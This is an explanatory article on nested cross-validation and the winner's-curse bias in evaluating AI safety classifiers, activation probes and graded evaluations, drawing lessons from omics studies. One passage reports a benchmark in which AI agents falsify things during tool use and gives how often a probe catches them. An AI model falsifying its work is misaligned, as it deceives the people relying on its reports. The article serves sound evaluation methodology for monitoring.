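# Nested cross-validation for AI safety classifiers and evaluations: what carries over from omics prediction

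## What does it mean to test a safety classifier on held-out data?

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's prompts, outputs or internal states as harmful or acceptable. AI companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, and researchers use them to look for signs of deception. To learn how well a classifier works, its developers test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples they set aside while building it. The score's reliability depends on how thoroughly they kept those examples out of the building process.

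Researchers who predict disease from molecular measurements had this problem in the 2000s, when many of their published tests did well on the data at hand and poorly on new patients. One remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats every choice about a model inside a loop and scores the result on data not used to make those choices. AI safety researchers often face a similar situation, with many settings to try and few trustworthy examples to try them on.

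### Few patients, thousands of measurements

"Omics" fields, such as genomics and proteomics, measure whole classes of molecules at once. Sung, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Molecular signatures from omics data*, describe the usual goal as a molecular signature, which is a set of molecular features and a fixed computation that turns them into a prediction for a new patient. The paper's example of a success is MammaPrint, a test approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which predicts the course of breast cancer from the activity of 70 genes.

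Omics datasets often have far more features than patients. One experiment can measure thousands or even millions of features in a sample, but each additional patient means another sample to collect and process. *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues, 2008) gives a typical size of 5,000 to 50,000 variables and 20 to 300 patients for studies using microarrays, which are chips that measure the activity of many genes together. Larger collections now exist. *Machine learning identifies proteomic risk factors across 23 diseases* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 proteins measured in over 3,000 patients, but that averages only about 130 patients per disease.

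Rare diseases are harder still. Eremija, Daines and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased autoantibody screening using nucleic acid protein programmable array*, looked for antibodies that mark PANDAS, a childhood disorder in which obsessive-compulsive symptoms or tics appear abruptly after a streptococcal infection. An estimated 1 in 11,765 children develop it each year. The team had 13 patients, 20 healthy children and 1,235 candidate proteins. With that many proteins, a few will separate the patients from the healthy children by chance, and anyone who picks the proteins that separate them best will pick some of those.

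### A classifier, a probe and a prompted evaluation

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety classifier in daily use. Smaller automated systems monitor requests to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and when one detects a request in the protected area of biology, a less capable model answers instead. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define protected content and retrained the classifier on new data, which cut fallbacks to the less capable model by about 85% in its own testing. This reduction doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through, but Anthropic also reports checking that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

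A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that works on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest one takes the vector of activations *x* at each of the *n* tokens (word pieces) of a prompt, multiplies it by a learned vector of weights *w*, and averages:

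score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the language model already computes the activations it uses. Google DeepMind's best probes performed almost as well as a classifier built on a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

In a prompted evaluation, researchers send a list of prompts to a model, and a grader, often another language model with its own instructions, scores each reply. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its grader to answer "yes" if the reply gives harmful, usable help with the request, and "no" if the reply refuses, redirects or stays too vague. For XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones, the paper counts a refusal of a safe prompt as an error. Such evaluations can be very large. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 7.1 million prompt-response pairs, each scored by two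 graders from different model families.

However, a large test set may contain only a few examples of some kinds. Kramár and colleagues report false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security that are all multiples of 1.64%. This suggests that they tested on 61 such conversations, a sample size familiar to clinical researchers.

### Fitting, choosing and reporting

Labelled data can do three jobs.

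Fitting sets a model's parameters, such as the weights *w* in a probe. An algorithm does this automatically.

Choosing means picking one candidate from several, where a candidate is any setting that someone tried, such as a layer of the language model, a set of proteins, a grader's instructions, or a threshold. In *Cross-validation*, Berrar (2024) distinguishes parameters, which training adjusts, from hyperparameters, which control the training and which people usually pick by comparing results. Choosing covers more than hyperparameters, since a developer who rewords a grading prompt after looking at the grader's mistakes is also choosing.

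Reporting estimates how the finished product will do on new cases.

Kramár and colleagues divided their prompts into separate training, validation and test groups, with no prompt in more than one. They fitted every type of probe 100 times on the training prompts, each time from a different random starting point, or seed. They used the validation prompts to choose the seed with the lowest error and to set the threshold. They then reported the error on the test prompts.

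If the same examples are used to fit a classifier, choose between versions of it, and report its performance, the score means little. Boulesteix and colleagues call testing on the fitting data by far the worst strategy from a statistical point of view, because a classifier built to suit those cases will usually do well on them. Most developers know this, but it is much easier to mix up choosing and reporting by accident, partly because the terminology is confusing. "Validation set" usually means data for choosing, but in cross-validation it often means the data behind the reported score, so it is safer to ask what the data was used for.

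### Ten prompts in five folds

Using separate groups for fitting and testing requires a lot of examples. With 33 children or 61 conversations, setting aside a third for testing leaves too few to fit on and too few to test on. Ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation gets around this by using every example for both fitting and testing, in different rounds.

Suppose a developer has ten labelled prompts, of which numbers 1 to 5 are harmful and 6 to 10 are acceptable. The developer divides them into five folds, each with one harmful and one acceptable prompt (1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on). Keeping the proportions equal across folds makes the cross-validation "stratified". The developer then sets aside prompts 1 and 6, fits a probe on the other eight, and uses it to score those two. The developer repeats this for each of the other folds, fitting a new probe each time. After five rounds, every prompt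 has a score from a probe that was fitted without it.

Suppose the harmful prompts score 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.31, and the acceptable ones 0.10, 0.74, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.05. If the developer decided beforehand to flag everything above 0.5, the probes misclassify the harmful prompt at 0.31 and the acceptable one at 0.74, so the cross-validated error rate is 2 in 10.

That figure estimates how well the recipe works, not how well any one of the five probes works. The developer would normally then fit a final probe on all ten prompts. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic because each of the five probes was trained on eight prompts, while the final one is trained on ten. When there are as many folds as examples, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation, which Eremija and colleagues used in their study of 33 children.

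### Thresholds and rates

An error rate treats both kinds of mistake as equal, and in safety work they seldom are. The threshold is the score above which a classifier flags a case. Moving it trades one kind of mistake for the other. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases flagged (medical papers call it sensitivity), and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases flagged. For the ten prompts:

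| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 5) | Acceptable flagged (of 5) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.78 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random acceptable one. Five harmful and five acceptable prompts make 25 pairs. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A value of 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1 is perfect ranking. (Pooling the scores like this assumes that the five probes score on roughly the same scale.)

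A classifier with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something, but at 1% it catches only 18.9%. Even 1% is a lenient limit for a busy service, because a million harmless requests would set off 10,000 false alarms.

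So someone has to use data to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted error on their validation prompts, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Leaving the threshold at its default is also a choice. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes at the default threshold of one-half would block roughly a third of benign requests that sound dangerous. With the threshold set instead to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a second collection.

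### Held out from what?

Examples are "held-out" in a weak sense if they weren't used to fit the classifier, and in a strong sense if they also weren't used to make any choices about it. Interpreting a reported number requires knowing which sense applies.

Cross-validation guarantees only that data are held out in the weak sense. Suppose the developer with ten prompts runs the whole five-fold procedure once for each of 32 layers and reports the best layer's AUROC. Every score behind that AUROC came from a probe that was not trained on the prompt it scored, but all ten prompts helped to pick the layer. This is flat cross-validation, which uses the same score to choose a candidate and to report its performance. Similarly, a developer who picks a threshold of 0.78 from the table above and reports a false-positive rate of 0% has used the same five acceptable prompts to choose the threshold and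 to measure that rate.

In a prompted evaluation, the weak sense of "held out", meaning not used for fitting, excludes almost no examples. If the developer fits nothing and only rewords instructions, every example counts as held out, including the ones that guided the rewording.

Eremija and colleagues show that the two senses of "held out" can give very different results. When they picked proteins using all the children and then cross-validated, they got an AUROC of up to 0.946. When they picked the proteins afresh inside each fold, without the child about to be scored, the best AUROC was 0.742. That was for a panel of 10 proteins, and they also report panels of 5, 20 and 50, which scored between 0.515 and 0.569. Quoted alone, 0.742 would be held out from the choice of proteins but not from the choice of panel size, because it is the best of the four results.

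Omics researchers have long known about this problem and still get it wrong. *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications* (Mohamadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies, most of them using omics data, and rated 72 at high risk of bias. The most common reasons included selection or tuning without proper nesting, small samples and a lack of independent validation.

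Probe studies differ in whether they choose a layer using the same data on which they report results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks one of 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation entirely within the training data and reports results on other datasets, so those results are held out from the choice of layer in the strong sense. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that read electrical recordings of the brain, compares choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on validation data. Using validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case.

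One paper can contain both, as the Gemini probe paper does. Kramár and colleagues chose seeds and thresholds without the test prompts, and they report that the best seed on the test prompts is frequently much better than the one they chose. Reporting that seed's result as their own would have been flat selection, and they didn't do it. But for a combined system, which passes the probe's uncertain cases to a language model, they swept the cut-offs and plotted the test results directly. They argue that this does little harm because they swept only one parameter. They also chose a probe design for their later experiments after comparing designs by test error. This probably makes the chosen design's test error look only slightly better than it should, since they passed over a design with a lower test error because its result was less certain. Still, the test data influenced the choice of design,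 though not the chosen probe's weights, seed or threshold.

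## How much does choosing and reporting on the same data flatter a result?

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a grading prompt, runs each one on the same 200 labelled replies, and reports the accuracy of the best. Even if every version would be right 80% of the time on an endless supply of replies, the best score will usually be above 80%, because some versions will do better than that by chance on these 200 replies and the developer reports the highest score.

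Selection bias is the average amount by which a chosen candidate's score on the data used to choose it exceeds its expected score on fresh data. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value the most.

### The best of 20 prompts

A candidate's score varies from one set of items to the next. If its true accuracy is *p* and the set has *n* items, the standard deviation of that variation, known as the standard error, is

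σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.0283

or 2.83 percentage points. With 200 items the variation is close to normal, so each score is roughly 80 + 2.83*z*, where *z* is a draw from the standard normal distribution. When the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest *z* wins. If the draws are independent, the average bias is therefore

bias = σ × *c*(*m*)

where *c*(*m*) is the expected maximum of *m* standard normal draws. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives its value as 1.539 for 10 draws, 1.867 for 20 and 2.249 for 50. For 20 prompts the bias is 2.83 × 1.867, or about 5.3 points. On average the developer will report 85.3% for a grader that is right 80% of the time.

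In practice the draws aren't independent, because all 20 prompts face the same 200 replies. If those replies happen to be easy, every prompt does well. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two prompts' scores. Each draw then has a part that all the prompts share, *u*, and a part of its own, *v*:

*z* = √*ρ* × *u* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *v*

The shared part raises or lowers every score equally. It can't affect which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero over many sets of replies. That leaves only the prompts' own parts to create a bias:

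bias = σ × √(1 − *ρ*) × *c*(*m*)

At *ρ* = 0.8 the extra factor is √0.2, or about 0.45, and the bias falls from 5.3 points to 2.4.

A developer can estimate *ρ* by counting the replies on which two of these prompts give different verdicts. The count will be about 64 of the 200 replies if *ρ* is 0, and about 13 if *ρ* is 0.8. For prompts that differ by only a few words, it will probably be closer to 13.

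### More candidates, more items and real differences

The table gives the bias in percentage points for equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 80%. The main figures are for independent scores, and those in brackets are for correlated scores (*ρ* = 0.8).

| Candidates tried | 50 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 (1.4) | 1.6 (0.7) | 0.8 (0.4) |
| 10 | 8.7 (3.9) | 4.4 (1.9) | 2.2 (1.0) |
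| 20 | 10.6 (4.7) | 5.3 (2.4) | 2.6 (1.2) |
| 50 | 12.7 (5.7) | 6.4 (2.8) | 3.2 (1.4) |

Most of the bias comes from the first few candidates. Going from 2 candidates to 20 more than triples the bias, but going from 20 to 50 increases it by only a fifth. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

Candidates are rarely equally good, and real differences between them reduce the bias because the top score then partly reflects higher true accuracy. Arbuzov shows that if true accuracies follow a normal distribution, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *λ*), where *λ* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true accuracy. If the 20 prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.83 points, the same as the standard error, then *λ* is one half for independent scores, and the bias drops from 5.3 points to 3.7. At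 *ρ* = 0.8, less noise can change which prompt wins, and the bias drops from 2.4 points to about 1.0.

Trying 20 prompts is still worthwhile in this example. With independent scores, the winner really is 3.7 points better than the average prompt, but its score makes it look 7.5 points better.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on a small language model run in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, as its true accuracy. They then drew 20,000 small test sets and picked a winner on each.

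When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the best configuration's true accuracy and 3.5 points above the winner's own true accuracy. When each configuration got its own eight questions, the winner's score was 18.9 points above the best configuration's true accuracy. For a fixed number of test runs, it's much better to score every candidate on the same items, because each score is based on more questions and the candidates share much of the luck.

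The normal formula can fail when scores are close to a limit. In three of the study's other comparisons, all eight candidates were more than 95% accurate. With eight items per candidate, a normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but Viakhirev and colleagues measured only 2.1 to 2.4, because no score can exceed 100%.

False-positive rates are often close to zero, so it is safer to calculate the chances directly. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 5% has a 4.4% chance of raising no false alarms on 61 harmless conversations, the number that the Gemini probe study seems to have used. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one will show a false-positive rate of zero.

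Correlation and real differences between entries can reduce the bias, as they do on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The benchmark tests AI systems on 500 software tasks, and in early 2026 it had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and their scores were independent, the formula would give a bias of almost 5 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias at 0.9 points by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the entries.

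Even that is large compared with the progress people infer from the leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimated biases from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. They also checked for the bias directly by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average.

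### Genes chosen before the folds

In omics the candidates included thousands of genes, and the bias could be far larger. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two cancer datasets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002). Other researchers had reported very accurate predictions on these datasets from two or three genes. The colon dataset had 2,000 genes measured in 62 samples, 40 of them tumours, and the leukaemia dataset had 7,129 genes measured in 72 samples.

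The earlier researchers had used all the samples to choose the genes. Ambroise and McLachlan call cross-validation internal if it is done after such a choice, and external if it repeats the choice inside each fold.

On the colon data, a simple linear classifier with three genes had an internal error of 6.5%. Its external error levelled off at about 15% once it used more than seven genes. On the leukaemia data, the internal error was zero with three genes, and the external error was about 5%. To check which kind of estimate was more accurate, Ambroise and McLachlan split the colon samples in half 50 times, trained a support vector machine (another linear classifier) on one half and tested it on the other. Its average test error was at least 17.5% for every number of genes, and the external cross-validation estimate was close to the test error.

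They then removed the signal by shuffling the "tumour" and "normal" labels at random. Over 20 shuffles, the internal error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The external error was between 40% and 45%, roughly what someone would get by guessing "tumour" and "normal" in the right proportions.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, reached the same conclusion with simulated data. They generated 20 profiles of 6,000 genes from a single distribution and arbitrarily put ten in each of two classes. A sound method should make about 10 errors in 20. A review that Simon published later that year, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, gives the results:

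| How they estimated the error | Result over many simulated datasets |
|---|---|
| Testing on the fitting data | Zero errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validating after choosing genes on all 20 profiles | Zero errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validating with genes chosen inside each fold | Median of 11 errors in 20 |

Cross-validating after choosing the genes helps so little because the left-out profile has already influenced the choice. Among 6,000 meaningless genes, about six will differ between the two classes at the 0.001 significance level by chance. They differ in these 20 profiles, including the one about to be left out, so that profile will tend to fit the pattern.

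The sound estimates ranged from 0 to 20 errors, so a single estimate from 20 samples can be badly wrong even when the method is unbiased.

Simon's review also describes a real case, the breast cancer study that produced MammaPrint's 70 genes. Among 44 patients who stayed free of disease, improper cross-validation gave an error of 27% and proper cross-validation gave 41%. The investigators reported the 41% only in an online supplement, and the 27% got more attention. MammaPrint later won approval, so an inflated first estimate doesn't prove that a test is useless.

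### The best of 124 classifiers

By 2009, researchers in most new studies were choosing genes inside the folds. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) asked how much bias remained if researchers did this correctly but tried many classifiers and reported only the best.

They built 124 classifiers from ten standard methods, varying the rule for choosing genes, the number of genes and other settings. They scored each one by five-fold cross-validation on the colon data and 102 prostate samples, again with shuffled labels. The median error across all classifiers and shuffles was 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. When they took only the lowest error among the 124 classifiers in each shuffle, the median over 20 shuffles was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data.

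The prostate result is easier to interpret because the dataset is nearly balanced, with 50 normal samples and 52 cancers. A classifier with no information should be wrong about half the time, so the 11-point gap is mostly luck. In the colon data, a classifier that always predicts "tumour" is wrong only 35% of the time. Several methods had typical errors of 36% or 37%, so part of the 12-point gap probably reflects a real difference between methods, but one that doesn't help tell tumours from normal tissue.

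Boulesteix and Strobl attribute most of the bias to the choice between methods. This holds for the colon data, where choosing the best method, along with a few settings, lowered the error from 43% to 34%, and also choosing the number of genes and the selection rule lowered it to 31%. On the prostate data, the two steps lowered the error by nearly equal amounts, 6 and 5 points. A team that tunes each method correctly can still make its result look better than it is by leaving out the methods that did worse.

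Boulesteix and Strobl also tried smaller samples with the real labels. Less data should make each classifier worse, but the lowest of the 124 errors barely changed as they cut the datasets to 60% of their size. It stayed at 12–13% for the colon data and 5–6% for the prostate data. The individual error estimates became noisier, which lowered the minimum by roughly as much as the loss of accuracy raised it. Someone who looks only at the lowest error may therefore not notice that they have too little data.

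They suggest reporting the best error alongside the best error that the same search finds on shuffled labels. For the colon data, these would be 11% and 31%. The comparison accounts for how many classifiers the researchers tried and how unequal the classes are.

### Severe and milder forms

*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (Lai, Reinders and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes a severe and a milder form of this bias. In the severe form, researchers choose or rank features using all the data, then cross-validate. In the milder form, they use only the training folds to choose candidate feature sets, but then pick the set that scores best on the held-out folds and report that score. Picking a classifier or its settings this way is the same mistake, which Varma and Simon measured in a 2006 simulation.

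The severe form usually biases the result more because the test cases helped shape the models that classify them, and the search may cover thousands of features. In the milder form, the test cases are used only to choose between finished models. There are fewer models to choose from than features, and the models tend to make the same mistakes, so the best-of-*m* formula gives a reasonable idea of the bias.

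McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, measured both forms of selection bias on 78 patients from the MammaPrint study. A classifier with 8 genes had an error of 15% when they chose the genes using all the patients, and 29% when they chose them inside each fold. But they had tried 14 numbers of genes, and 8 was one of the two with the lowest error. When they also chose the number of genes inside each fold, the error rose to 37%, no better than using all 5,422 genes.

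The severe form accounted for 14 points and the milder form for another 8. Those 8 points are only about six patients, so the exact size of the milder effect is uncertain. On a larger set of 240 patients, correcting for the milder form raised the error from 26% to 28%, which fits the expectation that bias falls as the number of cases grows.

McLachlan and colleagues also point out that if a study releases only its selected genes, nobody can correct the bias later, because repeating the selection requires the rejected genes too. A safety team that released only its best-performing activations would create the same problem.

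The bias can also mislead people about which methods to use. When Lai and colleagues made every choice using only the training data, ranking genes one at a time consistently outperformed more elaborate searches on five of seven cancer datasets. Several earlier studies had found the opposite. An elaborate search has more ways to fit noise, so it probably gains more from a biased test.

In AI safety, the closest match to the severe form is picking individual neurons by how well they separate harmful from acceptable prompts across a whole dataset, and then cross-validating a probe on those neurons. A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has 131,072 features, more than a typical microarray, and a team may have only a few hundred labelled prompts. Pasting test replies and their correct labels into a grader's instructions as examples is even worse, because it amounts to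 testing the grader on the data used to fit it.

Reporting the best of 32 layers is the milder form if the developer fits a new probe in each fold, and so is reporting the best of several fixed graders, checkpoints, random seeds or thresholds. For 32 equally good layers with a true accuracy of 80%, 200 prompts and *ρ* = 0.8, the formula gives a bias of 2.6 points. Neighbouring layers may well be more alike than that, which would make the bias smaller, but 2.6 points is enough to reverse a close comparison with another team's probe.

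The best-of-*m* formula probably understates the bias when a developer rewords a prompt after reading the grader's mistakes. The formula assumes that the candidates existed before anyone saw the scores. A developer who tries three wordings has *m* = 3, but writes each new wording in response to particular test items. For example, an instruction to treat questions about lock-picking as acceptable may be there only because the grader got one lock-picking question wrong. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the winner's curse in this kind of adaptive benchmarking.

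## How does nested cross-validation work, and what does it estimate?

Nested cross-validation repeats both the fitting and the choice between candidates in each fold, while flat cross-validation repeats only the fitting. It treats trying every candidate and returning the best one as a single fitting step, called the tuning procedure, and cross-validates that whole step.

### Two loops

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled prompts and wants to train a probe on the best of a model's 32 layers. The outer loop divides the prompts into five folds of 40 and sets one fold aside. The inner loop uses only the other 160 prompts. It divides them into five smaller folds, cross-validates a probe on each layer, and picks the layer with the best average score. The developer then fits a new probe on that layer with all 160 prompts and scores it on the 40 set aside, which were not used to choose the layer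 or fit the probe. After repeating this for each outer fold, the developer averages the five scores.

```
tune(data):
    split data into K inner folds
    for each candidate c:
        for each inner fold k:
            fit c on data without fold k
            score it on fold k
        average the K scores of c
    pick the candidate with the best average
    return that candidate, fitted on all of data

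nested(data):
    split data into J outer folds
    for each outer fold j:
        classifier = tune(data without fold j)
        score classifier on fold j
    return the average of the J scores

number to report  = nested(data)
classifier to use = tune(data)
```

With *C* candidates, one run of the tuning procedure takes *K* × *C* fits and one refit. The procedure runs once for each outer fold and once more to produce the final classifier, so the total is

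fits = (*J* + 1)(*K* × *C* + 1)

With five outer folds, five inner folds and 32 layers, nested cross-validation takes 6 × 161 = 966 fits, compared with 161 for flat cross-validation. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, use the *K* − 1 remaining outer folds as the inner folds, which lowers the count to *K*²*C* + *K* + 1, or 806 fits here. Either number of fits is practical for linear probes on saved activations, but seldom for a classifier that takes hours to train.

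Any step that uses the labels, including feature selection, belongs inside the tuning procedure. Steps that don't use the labels are less risky. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) remove nearly constant features before either loop, though they acknowledge that not everyone agrees with this.

### From Stone to Varma and Simon

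Nested cross-validation is older than omics. According to Krstajic and colleagues, the statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one, in a 1974 paper. Stone also described nested cross-validation, which he called the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". He used "double cross-validation" to mean a way of choosing variables and settings together, but many later authors use it as a synonym for nested cross-validation.

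Nested cross-validation attracted more attention after Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias in error estimates made without it. For each test, they generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 6,000 features and 40 samples split equally between two classes. In most tests, the features were random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples.

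Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. They chose the amount of pull by ten-fold cross-validation. The second was a support vector machine that used the three features that differed most between the classes, and they chose its two settings by leave-one-out cross-validation. They picked the three features afresh in each fold, so the only mistake left was reporting the score they had used to choose the settings. To find the true error, they tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

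They then tested nested cross-validation, leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop. They used shrunken centroids on data with no signal, and support vector machines on data in which ten features differed between the classes.

| Classifier and data | Flat estimate of error | Nested estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, no signal | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, no signal | 41.7% | not given | 50.0% |
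| Support vector machine, ten real differences | not given | 35.3% | 32.0% |

These are averages, but a researcher has only one dataset. For shrunken centroids, the flat estimate of the error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets with no signal. A researcher with one of those datasets would have claimed over 70% accuracy for a classifier that does no better than chance. For support vector machines, Varma and Simon give this share as 38% in their abstract and 22.2% in their results table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table also shows that the estimate was more than 20 points too low in 25.3% of the datasets, and with a true error of 50% the two shares should be about the same.

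The nested estimates are much closer to the true error rate, but a little too high. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the result for shrunken centroids, because with no signal a classifier is wrong half the time however many samples it has. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other. An average of 19 noisy profiles is slightly noisier than an average of 20, so the left-out sample tends to lie a little further from its own class's average than from the other's, and the classifier gets it wrong more than half the time.

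Tsamardinos and colleagues also warn that leave-one-out cross-validation can be badly misleading. They recommend limiting the number of folds so that each fold can have roughly the same mix of classes as the full dataset.

### The estimate belongs to the procedure

Ordinary cross-validation estimates how well a training procedure works, and in nested cross-validation that procedure includes all the tuning. In the example with 200 prompts, tuning might select layers 14, 14, 15, 17 and 21 in the five outer folds. The average score across those folds estimates the average performance of probes whose layers are chosen this way from 160 prompts.

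To get the final probe, the developer runs the tuning procedure once more on all 200 prompts and uses the probe it returns, even if no outer fold chose its layer. Flat cross-validation would have picked the same settings, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Nesting a tuning procedure therefore changes the performance estimate that the developer reports, but not the classifier.

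The settings chosen by cross-validation can vary a lot even when the data stay the same. Krstajic and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the number of components in a regression model for 322 chemical compounds. They repeated this 50 times, changing only the random split. The chosen number was 13 in 23 of the runs and ranged from 10 to 15 in the others. On another dataset, with 4,126 compounds, the choices ranged from 34 to 60.

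Such disagreement may be harmless. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found on simulated data that the chosen settings often fell in a broad region where quite different values work about equally well. But the developer shouldn't fix the most frequently chosen layer and run the outer loop again, because every prompt in the outer folds would then have helped to choose the layer, and the result would again be a flat cross-validation estimate.

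Even without any tuning, cross-validation says surprisingly little about the particular model someone has fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, distinguish two quantities:

- Err_XY is the true error of the model fitted on this training set.
- Err is the average of Err_XY over all the training sets of the same size that one might have drawn.

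For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is independent of Err_XY once the features are fixed. So if a developer's training labels happen to produce an unusually bad model, the estimate doesn't reflect it. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same features and newly drawn outcomes would estimate the first model's error equally well. In simulations with logistic regression, which many linear probes use, they found a small correlation between the estimate and Err_XY.

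Err is the right target for many research questions. Someone who wants to know whether probes can detect deception cares about the method rather than a single probe, which may do well or badly by luck. A company about to deploy one probe would rather know Err_XY, and estimating that requires examples that were not used to build the final probe, such as a locked test set.

### Bias, variance and error bars

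Like other cross-validated scores, the nested estimate is usually slightly pessimistic because each model trains on only part of the data. The bias is larger when the classifier is still improving quickly as data are added. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, a logistic regression with 20 features and 100 training cases had a true error of 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 cases, gave an average of 30.4%, and a single split that trained on 80 cases gave 33.3%. With a weaker signal, the corresponding figures were 39.1%, 39.6% and 40.1%.

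Using more outer folds reduces this bias but requires more model fits. In flat cross-validation, training on less data makes the estimate pessimistic, while choosing the best score makes it optimistic. The two biases may cancel, but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger.

The estimate also depends on how the examples are split into folds. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested cross-validation 50 times on 79 compounds, to predict which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%, and a single run could have given either figure. Krstajic and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure with new splits and reporting the mean, minimum and maximum. They used 50 repeats and ten folds in both loops, with up to 100 settings, for a total of up to 25 million combinations of a setting and a training set, but a handful of repeats would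 show whether the split matters.

Krstajic and colleagues treat the range from 13% to 23% as the likely range of the model's error on a large sample. That interpretation is too strong, because all 50 repeats use the same 79 compounds. Repeating the procedure averages out the variation from how the compounds are split, but not the variation from which compounds were sampled. If the true error is 17%, the standard error from 79 independent cases is √(0.17 × 0.83/79), or 4.2 percentage points, however many times they repeat the procedure.

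The usual formula for a confidence interval has its own problem. It takes the standard deviation of the errors on individual cases, divides by √*n* to get a standard error, and adds and subtracts a multiple of that. This treats the *n* errors as independent. In cross-validation they aren't, because every case helps to train the models that predict the others. A few odd cases can make many predictions worse at once. If *ē* is the average error over *n* cases in *K* folds, then

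var(*ē*) = (1/*n*)*a*₁ + ((*n*/*K* − 1)/*n*)*a*₂ + ((*n* − *n*/*K*)/*n*)*a*₃

where *a*₁ is the variance of one case's error, *a*₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and *a*₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. The covariances are typically positive, so the interval comes out too narrow.

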